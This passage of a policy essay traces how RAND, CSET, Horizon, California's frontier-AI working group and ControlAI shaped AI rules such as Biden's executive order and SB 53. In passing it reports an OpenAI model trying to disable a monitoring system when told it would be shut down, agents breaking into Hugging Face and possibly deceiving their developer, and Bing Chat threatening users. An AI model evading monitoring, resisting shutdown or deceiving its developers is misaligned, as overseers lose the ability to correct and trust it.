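RAND is an American non-profit that has done security research for the government for 75 years. It influenced the order through people who had recently been officials. Before joining RAND, Matheny and his colleague Jeff Alstott had both worked on technology at the National Security Council and the White House science office. RAND could therefore reach the White House privately through their former colleagues, as well as testifying publicly to Congress. In April 2023, Matheny told senators that large models could help people develop cyber and biological weapons (FCW, *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn*, 2023).

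Matheny had also founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in 2019. Its staff gather data that officials seldom have time to collect, such as who makes the machines that produce advanced chips, and run AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies. Dewey Murdick, then CSET's executive director, testified beside Matheny at a House hearing in June 2023 (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*) and beside Alstott that September (Senate Homeland Security Committee 2023, *Advanced Technology*). Former CSET staff also held government posts, including Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI.

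The Horizon Institute for Public Service recruits specialists in AI and other technologies, trains them, and funds them as fellows in a government office or think tank, where they answer to their host. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised an October 2023 Politico investigation into where these fellows worked. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators who worked most closely on AI with the majority leader, each had one, as did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two congressional committees that were helping to write AI rules. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to pay these salaries.

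The White House issued the order, but the list includes no White House office, so Horizon's role is the hardest to see. A fellow may shape a senator's bill without leaving a trace, because staff do not sign bills. The randomised trial of researchers matched with congressional offices does not settle whether fellows influence policy either, because its researchers advised from outside, while Horizon's fellows work on the staff.

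### One funder behind all three

All three organisations took money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many of the movement's members count AI among the gravest dangers to humanity. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million to start up. It gave Horizon $2.9 million in seed funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. It gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI, according to a letter from Senator Ted Cruz to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Matheny also linked the three, since he had founded CSET, ran RAND and sat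 on Horizon's board.

The funder, Open Philanthropy, published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) on its website. The post listed measures that Muehlhauser thought would reduce existential risk. He wanted the government to license frontier models and large computing clusters, require independent testing and make sure that clusters could be shut down quickly. He wrote that the opinions were his own, that experts disagreed about every item and that the post should not convince anyone. He also disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board, without shares or pay.

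### Where the figure came from

Developers train a model by running an enormous number of simple calculations, and 10^26 of them is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The number of calculations is a convenient basis for a rule because developers plan it before training starts, and models trained with more computing are generally more capable. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) set out several ways to choose which models to regulate, but noted that nobody had a rigorous method for predicting whether a planned model would be dangerous. It acknowledged that a limit on calculations was a substitute for such a method.

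| Date in 2023 | Who | Proposal or rule |
|---|---|---|
| April | Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy | License frontier models; for export controls, perhaps draw the line at as much computing as $1 billion can buy |
| June | Matheny, RAND | Report clusters of over 1,000 AI chips, training runs above 10^26 operations and models with over 100 billion parameters |
| September | Alstott, RAND | Report clusters of over 10,000 advanced chips; require security and outside assessment for models above 10^26 operations |
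| October | Biden's order | Report models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological data, and clusters able to do 10^20 operations a second |

Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, offered the House science committee 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold for training runs. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, told a Senate subcommittee that this was several times larger than the figure for any existing system. The order uses the same threshold for training runs, but its threshold for clusters, 10^20 operations a second, differs from theirs. Such a cluster would have needed roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of the best chips then on sale, far more than either man suggested. The drafters may have worked backwards from the training figure, since a cluster of that size, running at full speed, would reach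 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or less than 12 days.

The public record does not show who chose the lower figure for biological data. Alstott warned at length that AI could help someone cause a pandemic, but neither his recommendations nor Matheny's included a separate threshold for biological models. Such models are much smaller than chatbots, which would explain why the figure is a thousand times lower.

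The 10^26 figure was not unique to RAND either. *Frontier AI Regulation*, first posted in July 2023, also mentions it, though in a version dated a week after the order. It makes no definite recommendation and estimates that a training run of that size would cost about $100 million in computing. People working separately could easily have settled on the same number. Outsiders estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so 10^26 was the lowest power of ten that no existing model had reached. The White House could also have influenced RAND, if Matheny and Alstott had heard from former colleagues what it was already considering.

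According to Cruz's letter, which relies on Politico, Matheny said days before the signing that RAND had helped draft the order. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico, however, reported that RAND staff, including its senior information scientist, had supplied "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on Section 4, which contains the reporting duty. A spokesperson also told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order, which is consistent with the other accounts if his staff did the work. The drafts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which sentences RAND wrote.

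The record shows that RAND publicly asked for this reporting duty, with this figure, and then helped draft the order. It is only an inference that the figure came from RAND, and a weaker one that the order would have had no reporting duty without RAND.

### How much of RAND's list became policy

Cruz claimed that the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made to the Senate. Readers can check this claim against the order's text in the Federal Register (2023).

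| What Alstott proposed | What Section 4 of the order did |
|---|---|
| Report large clusters, secure them and check the identity of customers running very large computations | Required reports on clusters; told the Commerce Department to propose reporting and identity checks for foreign customers of cloud companies |
| Make frontier developers protect their models from theft | Made them describe their protections, without setting a standard |
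| Independent assessment before and during training and before release, with the option of holding a model back | Made companies hand over the results of their own safety tests |
| A safe harbour in which companies can share safety problems | Nothing equivalent |
| Identity checks by sellers of synthetic genetic material and of machines that make it | A framework to encourage sellers to screen orders and customers |
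| Compulsory screening of genetic sequences above a certain length | The same framework; researchers with federal money must buy from sellers who follow it |

So Cruz was right about the subjects, with one exception, but the order did much less than Alstott had asked for. It did turn specific worries about catastrophe into a binding reporting rule. Until the government had written its own testing guidance, companies had to report any tests of whether a model could copy itself, find flaws in software or help people make biological weapons.

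RAND's work met most of the conditions that Weiss thought necessary for instrumental use. The White House was about to make a decision, the order's text had a gap that a number could fill, and the president could act without a vote in Congress under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industry and national defence. The drafters also called the thresholds interim and told the Commerce Department to replace them, so they did not have to be sure the number was right.

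*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) called the order's computing threshold arbitrary, because efficient developers can build capable models with far less computing power. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), Heim, who worked at RAND, and his co-authors Pistillo and Van Arsdale accepted that computing power is an imprecise measure of harm, but argued that a threshold should only decide which models get a closer look. On that view, an arbitrary threshold is tolerable if crossing it places little burden on developers, as it did under the order. The argument would be much weaker if developers needed a licence to cross it.

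### The dispute over neutrality

Politico's critics of the network complained that Open Philanthropy had presented its own view of the world as neutral expertise, and that the focus on long-term dangers would distract Congress from rules that would restrain companies now. Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, added that the order protected established AI companies. He said Matheny belonged to the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. Anthropic had announced the trust on 19 September 2023, the day Alstott testified. It later reported that Matheny had left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, so Cruz's claim was out of date. Cruz was also wrong to call Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, since its money comes mainly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune.

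The claim about established companies is weak for the reporting duty, because only the richest developers could afford a training run of 10^26 operations, so small firms had nothing to report. As of July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model that large, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), though outsiders thought that one biological model had passed the lower threshold for such models. The claim fits the licences Muehlhauser proposed better, because large companies can absorb the cost of a licence and new ones may not be able to. Matheny gave his critics some support when he told the House committee that AI companies wanted oversight partly because it was "good for business".

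Defenders of the network reply that it disclosed its interests. Open Philanthropy published its grants, which is how Cruz could cite them, and Muehlhauser's footnote about Anthropic is a good example of disclosure. Alstott's testimony is a poorer example. A long footnote describes RAND's policy of disclosing who funds its published research, but adds that testimony is not a research publication, and the testimony does not mention Open Philanthropy. A senator reading it would have learned that RAND was independent, but not who was paying for work on the subject of the testimony.

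They also reply that the grantees disagreed with one another, but the disagreement was mostly about remedies. Matheny wanted reports, Alstott wanted reviews that could delay a release, and Muehlhauser wanted licences. All three thought the danger serious enough for the government to act. A legislator who heard RAND and CSET at the same hearing was hearing two organisations with a shared funder, and RAND's head, Matheny, had founded CSET.

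The strongest part of the reply is that Congress has few technical staff, so somebody outside has to explain AI to it, and without these groups it might have relied more on industry. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, Lazzaro reported, about four times what Open Philanthropy gave RAND for AI work in 2023. The sums are not quite comparable, since the companies also lobbied on tax, competition and much else. Scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s without much complaint, but those fellows come from many disciplines and funders, whereas the AI fellows came through one donor with a known concern. Having more funders would have met the objection without leaving the offices short of staff.

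### Brokers that officials see as partisan

Pielke's distinction separates the three organisations better than the charge of hidden influence does. CSET's database is close to honest brokering, because a legislator who wants weaker rules can use it as easily as one who wants stronger ones. RAND's witnesses were issue advocates, because each recommended a list of measures without setting out the option of leaving AI alone or the consequences of being wrong. Pielke considers that role legitimate, but they took it while speaking for an organisation whose value to officials depends on its reputation for neutrality. Horizon fits neither term. It describes itself as non-partisan and does not direct its fellows' work, but its choice of fellows affects which concerns reach the offices where they work.

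Carey Doberstein (2017), in *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, asked Canadian civil servants to judge the credibility of policy research after randomly switching the authors' names on some of it. They rated work they believed to be academic well above work they believed to come from think tanks or advocacy groups, regardless of its content. This would favour CSET, which belongs to a university, over an ordinary think tank. RAND, which many officials regard as a research institute, probably falls between the two. The study did not test how officials react when they learn that a source they trusted has a donor with an agenda.

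Partisanship makes this worse, because Democrats and Republicans already tend to draw on different sources. RAND was able to influence the order because its staff were close to the people running Biden's White House. That closeness also let Cruz treat RAND's advice as part of Biden's programme, although RAND has worked for presidents of both parties. Horizon may have protected itself better, since two of the four senators in Politico's account were Republicans.

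### What lasted after January 2025

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the order showed that governments can run a reporting scheme based on computing, but concedes that no government can independently verify the computing that companies report. The scheme also had little to handle before it ended, because the first models that outsiders judged to be above 10^26 operations, such as xAI's Grok 3, came out after the revocation.

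The 10^26 figure outlasted the order, as legislators in California and New York used it to define the models that their frontier AI laws cover. The proposal to screen purchases of synthetic genetic material also survived. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that check both sequences and customers. Screening has the advantage of addressing biological weapons, which Republicans had worried about long before anybody connected them to AI.

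In June 2026 Trump signed his own order on frontier models. It asked companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called this a notable departure for an administration that had resisted such proposals, and linked it to the risk that hackers would soon have AI tools able to find serious flaws in software. This suggests that new capabilities did more than any think tank to change the president's position.

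The government thus regained some early sight of new models, but only if companies agree. Under a clause quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), the order cannot be read as authorising mandatory licences. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had suggested approving models much as regulators approve medicines, but industry and others in the White House objected, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. A source told Axios that David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science council, had secured the short testing period and the voluntary approach. Sacks had contacts inside the White House, as RAND did in 2023, but he used them to argue for fewer obligations.

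The American think tanks adapted by relying more on arguments that Republicans already accepted. The Washington Examiner noted that effective altruists and national security hawks both tend to favour limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Effective altruists want to slow a dangerous technology, while the hawks want to stay ahead of a rival. Such an alliance can hold while both goals support the same policy, but it doesn't help with a rule that would slow American companies. The shift did not end the suspicion, since the Examiner's article was itself an exposé of Horizon's donors and placements.

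CSET kept to publishing data. Its AGORA database includes Biden's order, as *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, alongside later orders and state laws, and its editors now mark the entry "defunct". Compared with a list of recommendations, a database like this gains less under a friendly president and loses less under a hostile one. By 2026, outside investigators of AI incidents were presenting their own findings directly to some senators.

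### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Ada Lovelace Institute

In Britain, ministers and their officials write most legislation and the government normally has a majority to pass it, so a think tank gains more from persuading a department than from placing staff with individual MPs. The government has also built its own technical expertise at the AI Security Institute, so it depends less on outsiders to explain what a model can do.

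The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, in London, more closely resembles the American network. It works on extreme risks, including AI and pandemics, mostly by advising officials directly, and it relies on philanthropic donors. In 2024 it proposed a national system for reporting AI incidents, a narrower request than a licence. It advocates for attention to extreme risks, and its name makes that clear to the officials it deals with.

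The Ada Lovelace Institute, by contrast, is funded by the Nuffield Foundation, a long-established charity that supports research on education, welfare and justice. The foundation set it up in 2018 to make data and AI work for people and society. The institute's researchers study how AI affects patients, workers and people who claim benefits, and they commission surveys of public opinion. In a survey published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2025, 72 per cent of respondents said that laws would make them more comfortable with AI. Such figures give ministers evidence that the public would see regulation as legitimate, which expert warnings do not provide, but they do not measure how likely a catastrophe is.

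No one has documented a British counterpart to the drafting that Politico described. The British government has not brought forward a frontier AI bill to compare with think tanks' recommendations, so the influence of the Ada Lovelace Institute or the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is harder to establish than RAND's. If the two supported the same measure, their agreement would mean more to an official than RAND's agreement with CSET in 2023, because they started from different concerns and rely on different funders.

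## California's frontier AI law and the demand for more evidence

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk from AI, and called for rules based more firmly on evidence. He asked three experts to lead a report on the subject. In September 2025, three months after they published it, he signed SB 53, a second bill by the same state senator. This looks like a rare case of instrumental use, in which an official asked for evidence, received it and acted on it. Both California bills and the report are public, so anyone can compare their wording, whereas RAND's drafts for the White House are still private.

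### The bill Newsom vetoed

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training such a model, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. They would also have needed to be able to turn off any model they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A new Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance, set standards for audits and updated the definition of a covered model.

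According to Bustamante's summary for a European legal newsletter, Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024 on the advice of AI companies, dropping a planned state division on frontier models and the penalty for perjury. The Assembly then passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9.

Many opponents argued that the harm was speculative. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a letter to Newsom from Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties or help people make weapons. They also feared the bill would hurt American competitiveness. Supporters replied that waiting to observe this kind of harm would mean waiting for a disaster.

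Newsom agreed with the supporters on that point, writing in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected to how the bill chose its targets. He argued that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. It would also have applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model for something risky. He wanted a solution informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", but did not say what such an analysis would have to show before he would sign a law.

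His first objection is a reason to cover more models, and his second is a reason to ask less of those already covered. Senator Scott Wiener complained in a statement from his office that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and he called the suggestion that it lacked empirical evidence "patently absurd". The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, pointed out that Newsom had asked for mandatory safety protocols while rejecting a bill whose main effect would have been to require them. That fairly describes the bill's main duty, though its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models went further.

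### The working group and its method

Newsom announced the expert project along with the veto, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. They formed the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, so the bill's supporters had some reason to doubt the group would be neutral. But its draft's reviewers included both Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about how to treat extreme risks.

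*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) draws on published research, company documents, the International AI Safety Report and comparisons with earlier technologies, without new experiments. It counts predictions as evidence, on the grounds that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. It gives no verdict on particular bills.

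The group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 comments. Academics, businesses and non-profit groups each sent at least a quarter of them. In the final version, dated 17 June, the group added new evidence of risk and strengthened its criticism of thresholds based only on computing power. It also gave more emphasis to defining incidents narrowly, so that trivial reports would not bury serious ones.

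Newsom had asked about AI's trajectory. They reported that experts disagreed over whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that some evidence supported each view. If he had needed an agreed forecast before acting, he would still not have had one.

### What tobacco and oil companies knew

The report's main historical lesson concerns companies that knew more about a danger than the public did. In 1954 the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52 per cent higher among smokers. The same year, cigarette manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed doubt about the harm, while their own research confirmed it. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, but the first federal rule, two years later, required only a mild one-line warning on each packet. Weak federal regulation then blocked states that wanted to do more. Court cases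 eventually forced the companies to disclose what they knew, and a 1998 settlement cost them between $200 billion and $240 billion over its first 25 years.

The oil industry is a closer parallel to AI because its evidence was about the future. In 1968 researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute warned the institute that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after an engineer had told an industry task force that climate change could halt world economic growth. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that independent experts should check what companies say about their products' risks.

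They added that AI companies may not share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. Some commenters pointed out that AI developers already publish safety reports and let outsiders test their models. A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the dangers of tobacco and oil turned out to be real. To learn how often early warnings justify early action, researchers would also need cases in which experts raised an alarm and the harm never came. The comparison therefore supports making companies disclose what they know, but it doesn't help much in estimating how likely an AI catastrophe is.

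The report's third main case is the internet, whose designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a graduate student's program spread out of his control and compromised between 5 and 10 per cent of connected machines within a day. Researchers had known about the weaknesses for years, but by then fixing them meant changing a design that everybody used. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the chance to add safeguards early and easily does not last, which is close to Kingdon's idea of a policy window.

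### Catastrophic risk in the report

Following the International AI Safety Report, Bommasani and colleagues described the evidence on biological attacks, AI-enabled hacking and loss of control as growing but still unclear. Experts disagreed about whether large-scale harm was months or decades away.

The evidence had changed since the veto, mostly because companies had published more of their own test results. In April 2025 OpenAI expected that its models would soon be able to help novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic added safeguards to a model because it could not rule out that they were needed. Researchers also reported that an OpenAI model, led to believe that it would be shut down, tried to disable a monitoring system in 5 per cent of tests. Bommasani and colleagues thought that none of these laboratory results was likely to show an immediate danger. But they wrote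 that if the people who feared the most extreme risks were right, and "we are uncertain if they will be", the consequences of doing nothing would be extremely severe.

They favoured measures that would produce better evidence whichever side proved right, mainly more transparency and incident reporting. They did not try to resolve the evidence dilemma by estimating a probability.

### Two bills and a report, side by side

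Wiener introduced SB 53 early in 2025 and added its main transparency duties in July, after the report came out. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, describes the bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Working group's report (June 2025) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
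| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Computing power at most as a first filter; be ready to change the measure | Over 10^26 operations; main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plans | Adopt protocols before training | Publish safety and security practices | Publish a plan and follow it; no set standard |
| Power to stop a model | Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable; ability to shut down | No recommendation | None |
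| Outside checks | Audits to state standards | Independent testing, with legal protection for researchers | Disclose how far outsiders were involved |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users, narrow at first | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; the public may also report |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Consider covering contractors, and dangers that break no law | Protects employees who work on safety risks, including when no law is broken |
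| Oversight | New Board of Frontier Models | Consider using existing authorities | Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General |

Bommasani and colleagues described four things a law could use to set thresholds: the developer's size, the cost of the model, its performance in tests and its effect on society. They advised against ordinary measures of company size, because small firms can build influential models. Computing cost is convenient but a poor guide to risk, as critics of the threshold in Biden's order had pointed out. Test performance and effects on society are more closely related to the danger but harder to measure.

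SB 53 nevertheless combines the computing threshold with company revenue. It therefore does not answer Newsom's first objection to SB 1047, because the law still excludes small, specialised models, including any that are dangerous. The legislature acknowledged this in the law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, which says that further legislation might be necessary if smaller companies' models became dangerous.

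On transparency, the report relied partly on an index that scored leading developers on how much they disclosed. The developers averaged 31 per cent for disclosing how they reduced risks and 15 per cent for disclosing their models' effects after release. SB 53 should raise the first score, because it requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, but it does little to raise the second.

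### Did the report change minds?

Someone drafting SB 53 had evidently read the report closely, because the statute repeats several of its principles almost word for word. It also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how complicated that is to work out, and whether outsiders can check. These are the three practical tests that Bommasani and colleagues had proposed for thresholds.

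In SB 53, the legislature kept the parts about disclosure but dropped much of the checking, although the tobacco and oil cases had shown why checking matters. Bommasani and colleagues named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as key instruments for transparency. The legislature copied that sentence into the law without the third-party evaluations. Their report also recommends transparency as part of a "trust but verify" approach, and the matching sentence in the law ends before that phrase. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to satisfy opponents, according to the committee's analysis. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

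The votes do not suggest that legislators changed their minds. The Senate gave SB 53 its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and had already approved SB 1047 by 30 to 9. Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, did sign SB 53, but it was a much weaker bill.

This suggests the report provided political cover for a compromise. It gave Newsom a way to sign a law on catastrophic risk without appearing to reverse himself, and gave Wiener a text the governor could hardly disown. Industry politics had also changed, with Anthropic supporting SB 53, though the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress still opposed it. In his signing statement, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

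Still, a report used as cover can affect the law. Without the report, Newsom might have vetoed a second bill, or Wiener might have sent him one closer to the first, though nobody can know. The best-supported reading is that opposition from industry and the governor limited how strict the law could be, and the report shaped its contents within that limit. Weiss's successors would call this both symbolic and instrumental use of the report.

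### How much proof should a rule need?

The dispute over SB 1047 was partly about the standard of proof. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of earlier technology. A chatbot that repeats instructions anyone can find with a search engine adds little risk, but one that can also find and correct a beginner's mistakes may add a lot.

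Focusing on marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds to what already exists, is a sensible way to avoid blaming AI for old dangers, and Bommasani and colleagues advised policymakers to make it central. SB 53 contains a version of this idea. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that people can get in much the same form elsewhere. The approach works less well for loss of control. Older tools such as search engines don't evade their developers' control, so there is no earlier risk to subtract, and the marginal risk is the whole risk that experts disagree about.

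Casper and colleagues object that waiting for a high standard of proof favours whatever is easy to measure and whatever companies choose to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

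Casper and colleagues also think industries have used the demand for proof to delay regulation. In 1965, a year after the Surgeon General's report on smoking, a doctor told Congress that it should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues place these remarks beside Lofgren's letter about SB 1047 and invite readers to guess which is which.

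The exercise shows that the argument is easy to misuse, but it doesn't show that Lofgren was wrong. An honest sceptic and a tobacco lobbyist can make the same argument, so whether it is reasonable depends on the evidence available at the time. In 1965 there were large studies of people who had already died from smoking, but there are no such studies of AI catastrophe.

The more useful part of their reply distinguishes two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because such rules produce the missing evidence and a mistake leads to little more than unnecessary paperwork.

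They propose 15 process goals, including model registration, risk assessments by developers and independent experts, records of computing use, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine by February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI safety institute. On a plain reading, SB 53 meets six: basic information about models, internal risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, descriptions of security, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. It partly meets two more, on outside assessment and on making documents available. It does not require developers to register models or document their shutdown procedures.

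Casper and colleagues directed their sharpest criticism at *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Bommasani, Li, Narayanan and 14 others. The article called for strong evidence of risk before governments adopted highly committal policies. Casper and colleagues found its proposed milestones too vague to act on, and complained that five of its authors had not disclosed positions in companies that regulation might affect. The five included Li and Percy Liang, a senior adviser on the California report. A note added to the article later mentioned that some authors had other affiliations, without naming them. The California report also identifies Li by her university post. Li's company position doesn't refute her views, but a legislator weighing a call for more evidence would want to know who benefits from the delay.

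Bommasani and a larger group developed their position in *Science* in 2025, arguing that science should inform AI policy and that policy should help generate evidence. That brought them close to Casper and colleagues. Both groups want developers to disclose their safety practices, outsiders to test models without fear of legal threats, and somebody to collect reports of harm. Both also think strong restrictions need more justification than disclosure does, and neither believes a government must wait for a catastrophe before requiring anything.

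Casper and colleagues still differ from the California report in emphasis. They defend computing thresholds for process rules, while the report is more cautious about them. They also suspect that calls for evidence serve industry, while Bommasani and colleagues are more confident that companies' expertise and incentives can benefit the public.

Neither position settles when a government should move from disclosure to restriction. Under Lempert's approach, the law would specify in advance what evidence triggers stricter rules, but SB 53 does not do this. Its yearly review covers who falls under the law but not whether disclosure is enough.

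### What the law has produced so far

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must now publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, explain any major change to it within 30 days, and publish a safety summary with each new frontier model. Companies that already include such a summary in their technical documentation can keep doing so. A less familiar provision requires large developers, normally every three months, to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the catastrophic risk from models they use only internally.

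The public cannot read those summaries, because the law exempts them, along with incident and whistleblower reports, from California's public records act. The state's first anonymised accounts of incidents and whistleblower reports are due from January 2027. Outsiders can check whether a company has published its plan, but it is much harder for them to check whether the company follows it without an employee's report or an investigation by the Attorney General. The largest possible fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company subject to the law's full requirements.

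The first incident figures may also be hard to interpret. In the final amendments, legislators limited several categories of incident to events that cause actual harm. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 caused no reported deaths or injuries. Whether such a break-in counts would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived their developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe, and whether the test they were taking was designed to provoke such behaviour. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. If the state reports few incidents in 2027, legislators will need to know how many events fell outside the definition before treating that as good news.

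## ControlAI's briefings of UK parliamentarians

Unlike Newsom, who had asked his experts for a report, most of the British politicians ControlAI has briefed since 2024 had not asked for a briefing. ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Its staff meet lawmakers privately, explain why some scientists fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and ask them to sign a public statement. They have published detailed accounts of how they do this and how often it works, so outsiders can examine this campaign more closely than most lobbying.

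### From cold email to signature

Leticia García Martínez leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when she started. She first approached politicians with a known interest in AI, which was slow, and then emailed others as well. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she reports that more of the parliamentarians she emailed agreed to meet than she had expected. If nobody answered, she wrote again, because parliamentarians get so many messages that a reply often depends on an email being at the top of the inbox at the right moment.

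The introductory briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend. They explain the danger, answer questions and ask the politician to sign the campaign statement. They also try to ask which colleagues might be interested. Follow-up meetings cover specific steps a supporter could take in Parliament.

Signatories of the short, three-paragraph statement declare that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. They add that specialised AI brings benefits but superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and that the UK should keep its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful systems. They do not call for a ban. ControlAI's staff brought up a ban later, once supporters knew the subject better.

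In 2026, García Martínez updated her figures in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The latest figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an online post by lgonza and a co-author.

| Period | Meetings | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to mid-May 2025 | Over 70 parliamentarians briefed | One in three of those briefed |
| September 2024 to February 2026 | 140 introductory briefings, 14 of them with staff only | Over 100 in total |
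| To 5 May 2026 | Over 160 meetings | 125 in total; about 48.5 per cent of those who were not already supporters when they met ControlAI |

García Martínez delivered the 140 briefings herself, usually with a colleague. Of the people she briefed, 42 per cent were MPs, 35 per cent were members of the House of Lords and 22 per cent sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

Even if the conversion rate applied to all 160 meetings, it would account for only about 78 of the 125 signatures, so some 47 signatories must have signed without a briefing or before one began. lgonza and the co-author credit only 5 to 10 signatures to emails from constituents. Some of the others signed by email, and it would be useful to know how many, because an email takes far less effort than a meeting.

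The signing rate also rose over time, from a third in the first 70 meetings to about 60 per cent in the next 90. The first 70 produced about 23 signatures, which leaves roughly 55 from the rest. This is a rough guide, since some people briefed early may have signed late.

### What García Martínez says she learned

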